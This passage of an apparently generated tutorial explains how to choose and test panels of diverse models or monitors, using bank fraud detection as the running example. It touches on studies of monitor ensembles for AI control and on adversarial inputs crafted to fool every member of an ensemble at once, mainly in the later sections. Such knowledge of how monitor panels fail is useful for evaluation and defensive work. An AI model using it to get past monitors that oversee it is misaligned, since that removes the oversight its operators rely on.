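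The bank should instead resample the monitors:

1. Draw ten monitors at random from the ten, with replacement.
2. Form all the pairs in this sample, leaving out any that match a monitor with itself. Such a pair has a distance of 0 and a φ of 1, which would create a false relationship.
3. Calculate the correlation between the proxy and corrected φ.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and look at the spread of the results.

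In this example, the tenth monitor is missing from 35% of the samples. In those samples, all the remaining pairs have the same distance, so the bank can't calculate a correlation. This shows that the bank's result depends on one model.

The bank also runs a shuffling test, randomly reassigning the ten sets of settings among the monitors while keeping the measured failures fixed. The unusual settings land on the monitor with the unusual failures one time in ten, and the correlation is then −1 again. A result this strong would occur by chance 10% of the time even if settings had no effect on failures.

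If several monitors share a lineage, the bank should resample whole lineages, because close relatives provide little separate evidence. The example has only two lineages, so no analysis of it could establish a general rule. Resampling models also does not account for the uncertainty from the limited number of frauds in the test, which the bank can include by resampling the frauds at the same time.

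Vendor and architecture are categories, so the bank can compare pairs within a category with pairs across categories. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), a preprint on eight image classifiers from three architecture families, proposes dividing the disagreement between families by the disagreement within them. A ratio above 1 means that models from different families disagree more than models from the same family. For choosing monitors, the bank should compare corrected φ instead of raw disagreement, because one weak model will create a lot of disagreement within its family. The bank also needs at least two different models from each of several vendors, which the 21-judge panel did not have.

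The bank should fix the proxy's formula, including its scales and weights, before testing it on monitors that weren't used to choose them. Someone who tries twenty versions on the same ten monitors will probably find one that appears to work. If the proxy passes, the bank can use it to narrow fifty candidates to five, then test those five together on its labelled frauds.

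## Text, weights and internal representations as proxies

Once the models exist, engineers can compare the models themselves instead of their settings or vendors. None of the comparisons below needs cases with known answers, so the bank could run them on last night's payments, before anyone knows which were fraudulent. They differ in how much access they require:

| Object of comparison | Usual measure | Access needed |
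|---|---|---|
| Meaning of written answers | Cosine similarity of embeddings | Answers from both models |
| Patterns of characters in written answers | Normalised compression distance | Answers from both models |
| Weights | Cosine similarity of the weights | Weight files, and the same architecture |
| Internal representations | Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | The values inside both networks as they run |

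### Similarity of meaning

Semantic distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing the text. Vega-Barbas and colleagues used embeddings to compare psychotherapy texts. Semantic distance can be large merely because two models phrased the same idea differently.

In the preprint *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics. Two annotators judged whether the correct solutions in each of 80 pairs took the same approach or different ones, such as algebra and geometry. They agreed on 80% of the pairs. Semantic distance and a simpler measure, the overlap in two-word sequences, both sometimes rated two solutions with the same approach as further apart than two with different approaches.

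Part of the difficulty is that solutions to the same problem restate the same conditions and repeat the same set-up. Both measures were worse at telling approaches apart on problems where the solutions shared more words. Paraphrase causes the opposite error. Small rewrites, such as changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, were enough to push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

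For a larger test, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group solutions by approach. It matched the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It disagreed with the labels on 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed with each other, and on 10 of the 16 where they had not. The researchers then compared sets of four solutions and recorded how often each of five diversity measures gave the higher score to the set with more approaches. The measures did well at telling one approach from two, but much worse at telling two from three or three from four. On individual pairs, semantic distance was the weakest of the three measures tested.

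A measure of text diversity can rise while the number of approaches falls. Lee and colleagues trained a small model with a reward for correct solutions worded differently from each other. Sets of 16 correct solutions covered an average of 2.3 approaches before training and 1.5 afterwards, compared with 1.8 after training without the diversity reward. About 81% of the gain in text diversity came from more varied wording of the same approach. These tests included only correct solutions, so they don't show whether models with different approaches make different mistakes.

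### Compressing two answers together

A compressor shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together takes less space than compressing them separately. Normalised compression distance uses the saving as a measure of similarity. With C(x) for the compressed length of text x, and xy for x followed by y:

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

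Suppose one answer compresses to 400 bytes, another to 500, and the two together to 800. Their distance is (800 − 400) / 500, or 0.8. If they had no patterns in common, they would compress to 900 bytes together and the distance would be 1. Two identical texts would have a distance close to 0.

In a September 2026 preprint, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou tested whether this distance predicts shared errors. They proposed that two models can express the same meaning through different processes, and that the order of the characters retains some trace of the process. They gave 38 language models 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 answers per prompt from each model, and calculated the distance for all 703 pairs of models.

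The raw distance also depends on which characters a model uses, since one model may write more capitals or symbols than another. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou made 20 copies of each answer with its bytes in random order, which preserves the length and the bytes but destroys the words. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to predict the distance between the real answers from the distance between the shuffled ones. Their final measure is the average of the actual distance minus the predicted distance. It is positive when two models order their text more differently than their choice of characters would suggest.

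The adjustment separated pairs with nearly equal raw distances. A Granite and a Hermes model had a raw distance of 0.675, and GPT-5.6 and a Grok model had 0.678. After the adjustment, the first pair scored −0.047 and the second +0.013. In the published excerpts, the first pair wrote closely matching one-line titles, while the second expressed the same meaning at very different lengths.

### Shared wrong answers on ten benchmarks

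Tieman and Markou then gave the same models questions with known answers from ten benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and common misconceptions. Each model answered every question five times. For every two models, they paired each answer from one with each answer from the other to the same question, and kept the pairs in which at least one answer was wrong. The shared-error rate is the fraction of these pairs in which both models gave the same wrong answer.

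To allow for tempting wrong options, Tieman and Markou used the 36 models outside the pair to estimate the rate expected by chance:

expected rate = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)

p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and the fraction is the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is. The factor h is how often two wrong answers from the other 36 models match, averaged over the questions that both models in the pair got wrong at least once. The corrected score combines the observed and expected rates the same way kappa does.

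Suppose two models are each wrong 30% of the time, and wrong answers from the other models coincide 60% of the time. The expected rate is 0.6 × 0.09 / 0.51, or 10.6%. If the observed rate is 20%, the corrected score is (0.20 − 0.106) / (1 − 0.106), or 0.11.

This baseline doesn't correct for difficulty, because p₁ and p₂ are averages over a whole benchmark. Two models will still get a positive score if they fail on the same questions only because those questions are hard for everyone.

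To compare distance with shared errors, Tieman and Markou used partial rank correlation. They ranked the pairs on every variable, removed the part of each ranking that the control variables could predict, and correlated what was left. A negative value means that more distant pairs share fewer wrong answers:

| Distance | Held fixed | Average correlation over ten benchmarks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
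| Adjusted compression | Accuracy | −0.148 | −0.245 to −0.050 |
| Semantic | Accuracy | −0.019 | −0.108 to 0.070 |
| Adjusted compression | Accuracy and semantic distance | −0.216 | −0.309 to −0.122 |
| Semantic | Accuracy and adjusted compression | 0.160 | 0.074 to 0.246 |

"Accuracy" here covers both the pair's average accuracy and the gap in accuracy between the two models. The main result, −0.216, was negative on all ten benchmarks. Semantic distance had no clear relation to shared errors when only accuracy was held fixed. The two distances are so closely related that holding one fixed leaves only about 37% of the variation in the other, so the positive value for semantic distance in the last row is not a reason to prefer models that say similar things.

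The adjustment for characters was essential. Without it, compression distance had a correlation of +0.101 with shared errors when accuracy was fixed, so an engineer who used the raw distance to choose models would have tended to pick pairs with slightly more shared errors.

### What a correlation of −0.216 is worth

A correlation of this size explains less than 5% of the variation in the pairs' ranks. Suppose the bank uses semantic distance to choose between two pairs of models with the same accuracy. If distance and shared errors both follow bell curves, the more distant pair will have fewer shared errors about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. The ends of the published interval correspond to 54% and 60%.

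The measure is more useful for narrowing a long list. Under the same assumption, the most distant fifth of pairs would have shared errors about 0.3 standard deviations below the average for all pairs. Tieman and Markou's group averages make the measure look stronger, but they don't show the spread among individual pairs and were not adjusted for accuracy. The average corrected score fell from 0.167 in the least distant group to 0.086 in the most distant, while sorting by semantic distance changed it only from 0.141 to 0.139. Even the most distant group shared more wrong answers than the baseline predicted.

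The interval also understates the uncertainty in the result, because it reflects how much the ten benchmarks differ from each other, but all ten used the same 38 models. When Tieman and Markou resampled the models instead, the intervals for individual benchmarks excluded zero on only four of the ten. The correlation also depends on how they adjusted for accuracy. With accuracy alone held fixed, it was about −0.14 when they used ranks but only −0.03 when they assumed a straight-line relation. They argue that ranks suit the data better, which is plausible because the relation with accuracy appears to be curved.

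Tieman and Markou did not test whether panels of distant models perform better. For now, a bank could reasonably use the adjusted distance to decide which language models to test first, but not which to deploy.

### Distance between weights

Engineers can compare two networks with the same architecture by writing each one's weights as a list and calculating the cosine similarity of the lists. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* did this for the small digit classifiers whose members made almost identical predictions. The similarity between members was close to 1, while separately trained networks had low similarity.

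The BatchEnsemble design leaves its members little room to differ. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate networks have 4 million weights to adjust. Four BatchEnsemble members have one shared table of a million weights and only 8,000 numbers of their own. The preprint also trained larger networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how far the members' predicted probabilities diverged, where 0 means that they were identical:

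| | Accuracy on ordinary images | Divergence, ordinary images | Divergence, distorted images | Divergence, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | – | – | – |
| Four BatchEnsemble members | 93.8% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Four separate networks | 95.2% | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 |

The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results with larger networks and longer training, so the method may produce more diversity at a larger scale. However, the paper did not measure how much the members differed.

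A cosine similarity close to 1 is a good reason to suspect that two members are near-copies, but it is not proof. Changing one number in the final layer, such as a constant added to the fraud score, could reverse many decisions while barely changing the cosine.

Low similarity says much less, because networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function. Suppose a tiny monitor has two hidden units, the intermediate values between its inputs and its output. Unit 1 passes on the payment amount, unit 2 passes on the age of the card, and the fraud score is 2 × unit 1 − unit 2. Now swap the units along with their connections:

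| | Weights into unit 1 | Weights into unit 2 | Weights from the units to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Swapped | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −1, 2 |

Two versions of a model give every payment the same score, but the cosine similarity of their weights is −0.57. The 64 hidden units in a layer can be rearranged in about 10⁸⁹ ways without changing any output.

Matching up the units before comparing the weights would solve this example, but weights can also differ in other ways without changing what a network computes. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies networks with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, that calculate W₂W₁x from an input x. If Q is any matrix with an inverse, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because Q and its inverse cancel. The weights can therefore change continuously without affecting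 any of the network's decisions.

### Similarity of internal representations

A network's representation of a payment is the list of values that one of its layers produces when it processes that payment. Unit 5 in one network has no particular connection to unit 5 in another, so researchers usually compare how each network arranges a set of inputs. CKA, which Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, a preprint, describe as one of the most widely used measures, works as follows:

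1. Run the same N inputs through both networks and record one layer's values in each.
2. For each network, make an N-by-N table of the similarity between every two inputs. In the simplest version, this is the sum of the products of their values.
3. Centre each table so that every row and column averages zero.
4. Multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the results. Divide by the square root of the product of the two sums obtained by multiplying each table by itself.

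CKA ranges from 0 to 1. If each layer has only one unit, it equals the square of the ordinary correlation between the two units' values. Reordering the units doesn't change it, so the two tiny monitors above have a CKA of exactly 1.

CKA can still be low for networks that make the same decisions, since the matrix Q can change how a layer arranges its inputs. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this by choosing weights for a network that sorts items into a hierarchy, so that it solved the task perfectly while its hidden layer arranged the items in the shape of an elephant. CKA can also be 1 for monitors that make different decisions, if their hidden layers are identical but their final layers weigh the values differently. Braun and colleagues found that representations are again connected to the task in networks whose output is robust to small random changes in their weights, because these networks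 have much less freedom in how they represent the inputs.

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) states that two models with different outputs must have different representations in some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference, but that models with the same outputs may still have different representations. It also warns that two models can agree on a test set because its inputs are easy, and then disagree on unfamiliar ones.

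How closely the two are related in trained networks is a matter for measurement. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, compared 24 measures of representational similarity. In one test, they trained ten models on each dataset, with only the random seed changing, and checked whether pairs with more similar representations also gave more similar output probabilities. They published these rank correlations for one dataset and architecture in each of three fields:

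| | Graphs | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Best of the 24 measures | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Worst of the 24 measures | −0.18 | −0.32 | −0.41 |

A different measure performed best in each field. Averaged over the benchmark's six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Khandaita and Gerken report higher correlations with output differences for language and images, using new measures that can combine several layers instead of comparing only one.

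These correlations are larger than Tieman and Markou's, but they come from an easier test. Klabunde and colleagues used models that differed only in their seed, to exclude other influences, so their results don't show whether CKA can rank models from different vendors. They also compared all outputs, right or wrong, so two models could score as similar because both were accurate.

To calculate CKA, the bank has to run both monitors on the same payments, which also gives it their decisions. It can then count disagreements directly, without labels, instead of predicting them from the hidden layers. Using CKA to choose monitors would be worth the extra work only if it predicted joint misses better than disagreement does, for instance on types of fraud missing from the bank's data. The ReSi benchmark did not test whether it does.

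## Whether a higher diversity score means a better panel

It makes sense for a bank to choose the panel with the highest diversity score only if panels with higher scores make fewer mistakes. An exact formula shows when this is true for panels that average numerical predictions, but for panels that vote, most of the evidence comes from experiments.

### Member error and spread

Suppose the bank uses three models to predict how much it will lose on a stolen card, and averages their predictions. The models predict 96, 108 and 114 euros, so the panel predicts 106. The true loss is 100. The panel's squared error is 6², or 36. The members' squared errors are 16, 64 and 196, with an average of 92.

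Each member's error is its distance from the panel's prediction plus the panel's distance from the truth. For the first model, −4 = −10 + 6. Squaring such a sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The product terms cancel when averaged over the members, because the members' distances from their own average (−10, 2 and 8) add up to zero. This leaves:

panel's squared error = average squared error of the members − spread

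The spread is the average squared distance of the members from the panel's prediction, which here is (100 + 4 + 64) / 3 = 56. Subtracting it from the members' average squared error of 92 gives the panel's squared error, 36.

The spread is never negative, so the panel's squared error is never larger than its members' average. It can still be larger than the best member's, as it is here, where the first model alone has a squared error of 16.

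More spread reduces the panel's error only if the members' own errors don't rise by as much:

| Predictions (true loss 100) | Average member error | Spread | Panel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96, 108, 114 | 92 | 56 | 36 |
| 86, 110, 122 | 260 | 224 | 36 |
| 96, 92, 114 | 92 | 91.6 | 0.4 |

In the second row, every model is twice as far from the panel's average as in the first. The spread is four times as large, but the members' errors grow by as much as the spread does, so the panel is no more accurate. In the third row, the second model is still wrong by 8 euros, but in the other direction. The members are as accurate as before, and the extra spread removes almost all of the panel's error.

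Krogh and Vedelsby proved this formula in 1994, and people often cite it as the reason why ensembles work. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, point out that it holds only for squared error and an ordinary average. They prove similar results for several other losses, including cross-entropy, which penalises a model for assigning a low probability to the right answer. Averaged over all the training sets the models might have had, these results take the form:

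expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity

Wood and colleagues argue that builders should not try to maximise diversity, because they have to balance it against bias and variance. Bias is the error in a model's typical prediction, and variance is how much its predictions change with the training data. Diversity is how much the members disagree, whatever the right answer is. Each loss needs its own way of combining the members. For cross-entropy, the panel takes a geometric mean of the members' probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1.

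When each answer is either right or wrong, the same amount of disagreement can make a majority vote better or worse than the average member, depending on which answer is right. Suppose three monitors vote two to one. If the two are right, the vote is right although a third of the members are wrong, so it does better than the average member. If the two are wrong, the vote is wrong although a third of the members are right, so it does worse.

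In 2003, Kuncheva and Whitaker calculated their ten diversity measures for many teams of classifiers, simulated and real, and checked how closely each measure tracked the team's accuracy. On real problems the relationships were weak and inconsistent, and no measure did clearly better than the rest. Ali notes that later studies repeatedly found the same, and attributes part of the problem to the measures' dependence on the members' accuracy.

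### An audit of 31,900 panels

Kim revisited the question with 30 language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. The audit covers all 31,900 possible panels of two, three or four of these models on 356 multiple-choice questions. It measures each panel's gain over its best member, which is the accuracy of the majority vote minus that of the panel's most accurate model.

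In every panel, some member was right on a question that the best member got wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between answers would always have beaten the best member. Majority voting did so in only 9.98% of the three-member panels, or about 405 of 4,060.

This comparison slightly favours the best member, because the model with the highest score on a set of questions often got there partly by luck. When Kim picked the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 18.71% of three-member panels.

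The share for all sizes together, 1.27%, is weak evidence about voting because Kim counted a vote as right only if more than half the members were right. Under this rule, a two-member panel could never beat its better member, and a two-two split counted as a mistake. No four-member panel beat its best member under this rule, but about 4.5% did when the most common answer was taken as the panel's answer.

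Kim then correlated five diversity measures with the gain, using ranks. Four of them are disagreement, the double-fault rate, the Jaccard overlap and strict diversity (how often at least one of two models is wrong). The fifth, focal diversity, takes the questions that each member fails and measures how rarely the others fail them too. A positive value in the table means that three-member panels with higher scores gained more:

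| Measure | No adjustment | Adjusted for the best member's accuracy | Adjusted for best and average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | −0.650 | −0.799 | +0.339 |
| Disagreement | −0.667 | −0.742 | +0.292 |
| Focal diversity | −0.537 | −0.532 | +0.049 |
| Jaccard overlap | +0.537 | +0.530 | −0.226 |
| Double-fault rate | −0.449 | −0.815 | −0.432 |

In the unadjusted figures, panels that disagreed more gained less, and panels whose failures overlapped more gained more. Accuracy explains much of this apparent harm from diversity, because weaker panels disagree more and two weak models can outvote a strong one. Adjusting only for the best member's accuracy doesn't correct for this, because high disagreement then mostly indicates that the other members are weak.

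Four of the five measures change sign once average accuracy is also taken into account. The new signs look more sensible, but some are fragile. Strict diversity fell from +0.339 to +0.092 when Kim adjusted for accuracy more flexibly, and to about zero in a smaller pool of 16 models. Only the double-fault rate was negative in every column.

For a panel of three, simple counting explains most of that result. Adding up the double-fault rates of the three pairs counts each question that exactly two members fail once, and each question that all three fail three times. A majority vote fails once on either kind of question. Therefore:

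vote's failure rate = 3 × average double-fault rate − 2 × all-fail rate

If the best member's accuracy stays the same, a higher double-fault rate must reduce the gain unless the all-fail rate rises too. Kim also finds the negative sign unsurprising. The more useful finding is that popular diversity scores contain little other information about the gain.

The association ranged from about −0.18 to −0.57 across different sets of models, questions and benchmarks. It was only about −0.2 on hard questions and close to zero among nine models from Chinese developers. The double-fault rate was also poor at identifying the few three-member panels that would beat their best member. Kim measured it on half of the questions and used it to predict which panels would do so on the other half. It ranked a winning panel above a losing one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

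### Why competent members agree

A simple model with one shared factor explains how accuracy affects agreement. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, a preprint on panels of monitors, writes a monitor's score for a case as:

score = ability × detectability + own error

Detectability is how visible the signs of trouble are in that case, and it is the same for every monitor. Ability is how closely the monitor's score follows those signs.

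Suppose the bank rescales the scores and detectability to have a variance of 1, and the monitors' own errors are independent. A monitor's ability is then the correlation between its score and detectability, and the correlation between two monitors' scores is the product of their abilities. With strong monitors of ability 0.9 and weak ones of ability 0.3, averaging the two scores gives:

| Pair | Correlation between the two scores | Ability of the better monitor | Ability of the averaged score |
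|---|---|---|---|
| Two strong | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| One strong, one weak | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Two weak | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Choosing the least correlated pair would select the two weak monitors, which are by far the worst. Their scores differ because they are mostly random error, while strong monitors agree because they detect the same cases. Averaging removes some of that error, so it improves the weak pair more than the strong pair, but the weak pair remains much worse than one strong monitor. Adding a weak monitor to a strong one with equal weight gives a worse result than the strong monitor alone, even though their scores have a low correlation.

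Two monitors' scores also correlate more when the monitors make the same errors, for instance because they learned from the same faulty data. A high correlation can therefore mean that both monitors are good or that they make the same errors, and only the second is a concern for builders.

*Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* (Koran, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that panels of varied monitors detected more than panels of identical copies, and that the best panels combined strong monitors that had low correlation with each other. Jha found that the benefit of a panel shrank as its monitors improved, and that choosing monitors from different lineages did not detectably help.

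The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Koran and colleagues measured the gain over a single baseline monitor, while Jha measured it over the panel's best member. Suppose the bank's standard monitor catches 50% of frauds, a better one catches 70%, and a panel that includes both catches 68%. The panel is 18 percentage points better than the standard monitor and 2 points worse than its best member. Jha also reproduced the earlier benefit by using the easier baseline.

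### Rescues and damage

When a builder adds a weaker model to a stronger one, the accuracy gap between them matters as well as the overlap in their failures. In the earlier test of monitors A and B on 1,000 frauds, B caught 40 of the frauds that A missed, and A caught 60 of the frauds that B missed. If the bank combined them in a weighted vote, the 40 would be chances for B to rescue A, and the 60 would be chances for B to spoil a correct decision. Ali calls these rescue and damage. Damage always exceeds rescue by the gap in accuracy, here 20 frauds. (If either flag blocks a payment, B can't undo A's catches, and the cost of adding B is its false alarms.)

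Rescue depends on the corrected φ, which measures how far a pair is from independence after allowing for unequal failure rates. If the stronger model has accuracy p and the weaker one q, then:

rescue = q × (1 − p) × (1 − corrected φ)

damage = rescue + (p − q)

To combine two models, Ali pooled the 24 answers that each gave to a question, with 60% of the weight on the stronger model and 40% on the weaker one. The weaker model could then change the result only where the stronger one's answers were divided. On the 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the pooled vote achieved 33.8% of the possible rescues and suffered 16.5% of the possible damage, on average. This gives an estimate of the gain:

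gain ≈ 0.338 × rescue − 0.165 × damage

Two pairs with nearly the same corrected φ can have very different prospects. The table applies this estimate to two of Ali's pairs, both led by Gemma 4 31B, which was right on 69.0% of the questions:

| Second model | Its accuracy | Corrected φ | Rescue | Damage | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 67.9% | 0.66 | 7.2% | 8.3% | +1.1 points |
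| MedGemma 27B | 46.7% | 0.68 | 4.6% | 26.9% | −2.9 points |

The measured gain for the first pair was 1.5 points.

Across the 45 pairs, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured gain on these questions. Ali applied it unchanged to two other tests, and the correlation was 0.51 on 198 science questions and 0.84 on 98 digital forensics tasks. Corrected φ alone did as well as the full estimate on the original questions (−0.85), but its correlations on the other tests were only −0.40 and −0.42. On the science questions, the estimate put pairs in a useful order, but its typical error in the size of the gain was 1.9 points, worse than the 1.7 points from predicting no gain.

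This 60:40 vote beat the stronger model for fewer than half of the 45 pairs on every set: 20 on the original questions, 11 on the science questions and 7 on the forensics tasks. On the forensics tasks, 35 of the pairs could not beat their stronger model with any of the weights Ali tried.

Builders who have already collected repeated answers don't need the estimate. Pooling two answers per question from each model and measuring the gain directly ranked the pairs better than the estimate did (0.90 compared with 0.73). With only one answer from each model, a 60:40 vote always follows the stronger model, so the gain can't be measured directly and the estimate is useful.

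### Choosing members by information

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026, preprint) studies which models to choose when a builder can use only a few. For yes-or-no decisions, it proves that picking the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. Diversity scores therefore matter only because errors are correlated.

One method for choosing among correlated models uses mutual information, which measures how much the models' answers reduce uncertainty about the correct answer. It starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one that provides the most information beyond the answers of those already chosen. A model that repeats the panel's answers adds little, and so does a weak model whose unusual answers are mostly noise.

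They tested this with 12 models on medical exam questions, which they had turned into 8,366 yes-or-no questions. They used 80% of the questions to choose the models and learn how to combine their answers, and the rest for testing:

| Method of choosing five models | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Most accurate | 17.0% |
| Most new information | 16.3% |

The difference is small, about 12 of the test's 1,673 questions. On a broader exam, choosing four models by information reduced the error rate from 15.0% to 14.4%.

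A simpler method, which rewards accuracy and penalises any similarity between models' answers, even when both are right, did worse than the information method. For its third medical model, it picked GPT-4.1 nano, which answered only 66.8% of questions correctly and ranked eleventh of the twelve models. The information method picked Qwen3-235B, which was 77.4% accurate and came from a different developer than the first two.

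Turkmen and colleagues also calculated how far adding models can reduce errors. Like Chen, they assumed that a language model fails when its hidden score on a question is too low. If every model has error rate ε and every pair of hidden scores has correlation ρ, even an unlimited number of models combined in the best possible way have an error rate of:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. The hidden scores of the 12 medical models had an average correlation of 0.55. At that correlation, a panel of models that are each wrong 20% of the time could never get its error rate below about 12.8%. The shared part of the errors doesn't average out, which is also why the effective number of members has a ceiling.

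Real panels can get worse before they reach this limit. On the broader exam, the error rate was about 17.1% with all 13 available models, higher than with four. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, and the method had to learn the best decision for each pattern from only 8,000 questions.

### Comparing panels of the same size

Panel size can make diversity look more useful than it is. In an August 2026 preprint, *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues formed 498 panels of 2 to 25 members from 25 language models and had them forecast real events. They measured diversity by comparing embeddings of the models' written reasoning on unrelated problems, so they could score a panel before it made any forecasts.

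On one set of 100 forecasting questions, panel size had a correlation of 0.505 with panel score, so any measure that grows with size would also seem to predict success. Coverage, the range of reasoning styles in a panel, was one such measure. Its correlation with score was 0.298 across all panels but only 0.091 among panels of similar size.

Disagreement in reasoning still had a correlation of 0.211 with the score among panels of similar size. On a second set of 100 questions, the correlation was −0.010. Chetlapalli and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the panels combined answers. Answers in the second set were probabilities, and the panel took their median, which may remove the effect of disagreement. On the first set, panels often had to choose one of several competing answers. This explanation is plausible, but the study has only one question set of each kind.

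Even on the first set, panels chosen by disagreement did not reliably beat random panels of the same size. One method sorted the models into three groups by similarity of reasoning and took the four most dissimilar models from each. The resulting panel of twelve scored lower than 947 of 1,000 random panels of that size.

Taking the most typical model from each group worked better. This panel of three scored 0.302 on the first set and 0.810 on the second, compared with 0.296 and 0.800 for all 25 models, at about a fifth of the cost. The second set has 100 questions, so the difference there is a single forecast. On the first set, panels often had several answers tied for first place, and the arbitrary tie-breaking rule could change scores by more than the differences between methods.

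### Choosing a panel and testing it

No diversity score predicts gains well enough to replace testing the panel itself. The bank can use these scores to shorten its list of candidates, but it should then measure how the remaining panels perform.

The bank also needs to choose a panel on one set of cases and test it on another. Suppose it tries all 4,060 panels of three from 30 monitors, each panel in truth performs exactly as well as its best member, and each measured gain over that member has a random error of about 1 percentage point. If the errors were independent, the top panel would appear to gain about 3.6 points by luck alone. Panels that share members have related errors, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

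A fair test has five steps:

1. Split the labelled cases at random into two halves, keeping near-duplicates together.
2. On the first half, choose the best single monitor and the best panel. Judge panels by their misses under the rule the bank will actually use, such as blocking a payment on any flag, and set thresholds so that all options raise the same number of false alarms.
3. Fix the members, thresholds, weights and combining rule.
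4. On the second half, run the panel, the best monitor once, and the best monitor as many times as the panel's budget allows.
5. Compare their misses fraud by fraud, and check that their false-alarm rates are still similar.

Ali shows that it helps to choose the weights as well as the members. In 500 random splits of the multiple-choice questions, pairs with equal weights scored on average 0.77 points lower than the stronger model in the pair, while pairs with weights chosen on the other part of the questions scored 0.51 points higher.

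The repeated runs in step 4 show whether the benefit comes from having different models or just from asking more than once. The bank should match them to the panel by total cost rather than by number of calls, because the price of a call can differ greatly between models, by a factor of roughly 100 among the 25 in the forecasting study. If the best monitor always gives the same score to the same payment, repeating it is pointless, and the bank should compare the panel with the strongest single monitor it could buy for the same money.

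Suppose the second half contains 1,000 frauds. The best monitor misses 60 of them in one run, three runs of it together miss 55, and a panel of three different monitors at the same cost misses 48. The panel misses the fewest, but its lead of 7 over the repeated runs could be chance. It catches 22 frauds that the repeated runs miss, and misses 15 that they catch. If the two options were equally good, each of those 37 frauds would be equally likely to be caught by either one, and a difference of up to about 12 would be unremarkable.

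If the same pattern continued, the bank would need data on about 3,000 frauds before the panel's advantage passed the usual 95% confidence threshold. Until then, it has little reason to maintain three different monitors when three runs of one may do as well.

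## Whether measured independence holds in use and under attack

A joint miss rate or a φ is an average over the cases in a test. If fraudsters start behaving differently, the average changes, even if the monitors stay the same.

The two monitors in the earlier example each miss 1% of ordinary frauds and half of disguised ones, independently within each type. Their results depend on how common disguised frauds are:

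| Share of frauds that are disguised | Each monitor's miss rate | Joint miss rate | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.26% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 5.9% | 2.5% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 25.5% | 12.5% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 45.1% | 22.5% | 0.09 |

A bank that tested the pair when 1% of frauds were disguised would find two or three joint misses in 1,000 frauds. If half of all frauds were later disguised, the pair would miss 125 in 1,000. The bank could not predict this increase from φ, which is lowest in the last row, where the pair misses the most frauds. φ is low there because nearly all the frauds are equally hard.

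The bank can prepare by measuring the joint miss rate for each type of fraud separately and recalculating the total for other mixes. But a random sample of 1,000 frauds would include only about ten disguised ones in the first row. If both monitors missed three of those ten, the true joint miss rate for disguised frauds could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The bank also can't recalculate for a type of fraud that didn't exist when it ran the test.

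Fraudsters also change the mix of frauds on purpose. Someone who finds a disguise that gets past both monitors will use it again, so tests on past frauds can greatly underestimate future losses.

### Inputs crafted to fool several models

The best-studied attacks of this kind are on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model err, often with changes too small for a person to notice. *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes early studies in which inputs crafted against one model also fooled models with other architectures or training data. This transfer was uneven, and two fooled models often chose different wrong labels. That can split the wrong votes when there are many labels, but fooled monitors that can only flag or clear a payment all give the same wrong answer.

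He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested three combinations of defences, and all three failed against an attacker who chose small input changes to defeat the whole combination. Two of the combinations had components designed to work together, and the third combined three independent defences. Researchers had hoped that combining defences would stop most attacks because transfer was uneven.

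Researchers continued to pursue the idea after this result. *ATHENA* (2020) trained many weak defences, each on images transformed in a different way, and argued that they complement each other as their number and variety grow. Liu and colleagues reported promising early results for ensembles chosen for their disagreement, but the attackers didn't know the ensemble's members or strategy. An ensemble can do well against inputs crafted for one outside model and still fail against inputs crafted for all its members at once.

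### Training members to have different weaknesses

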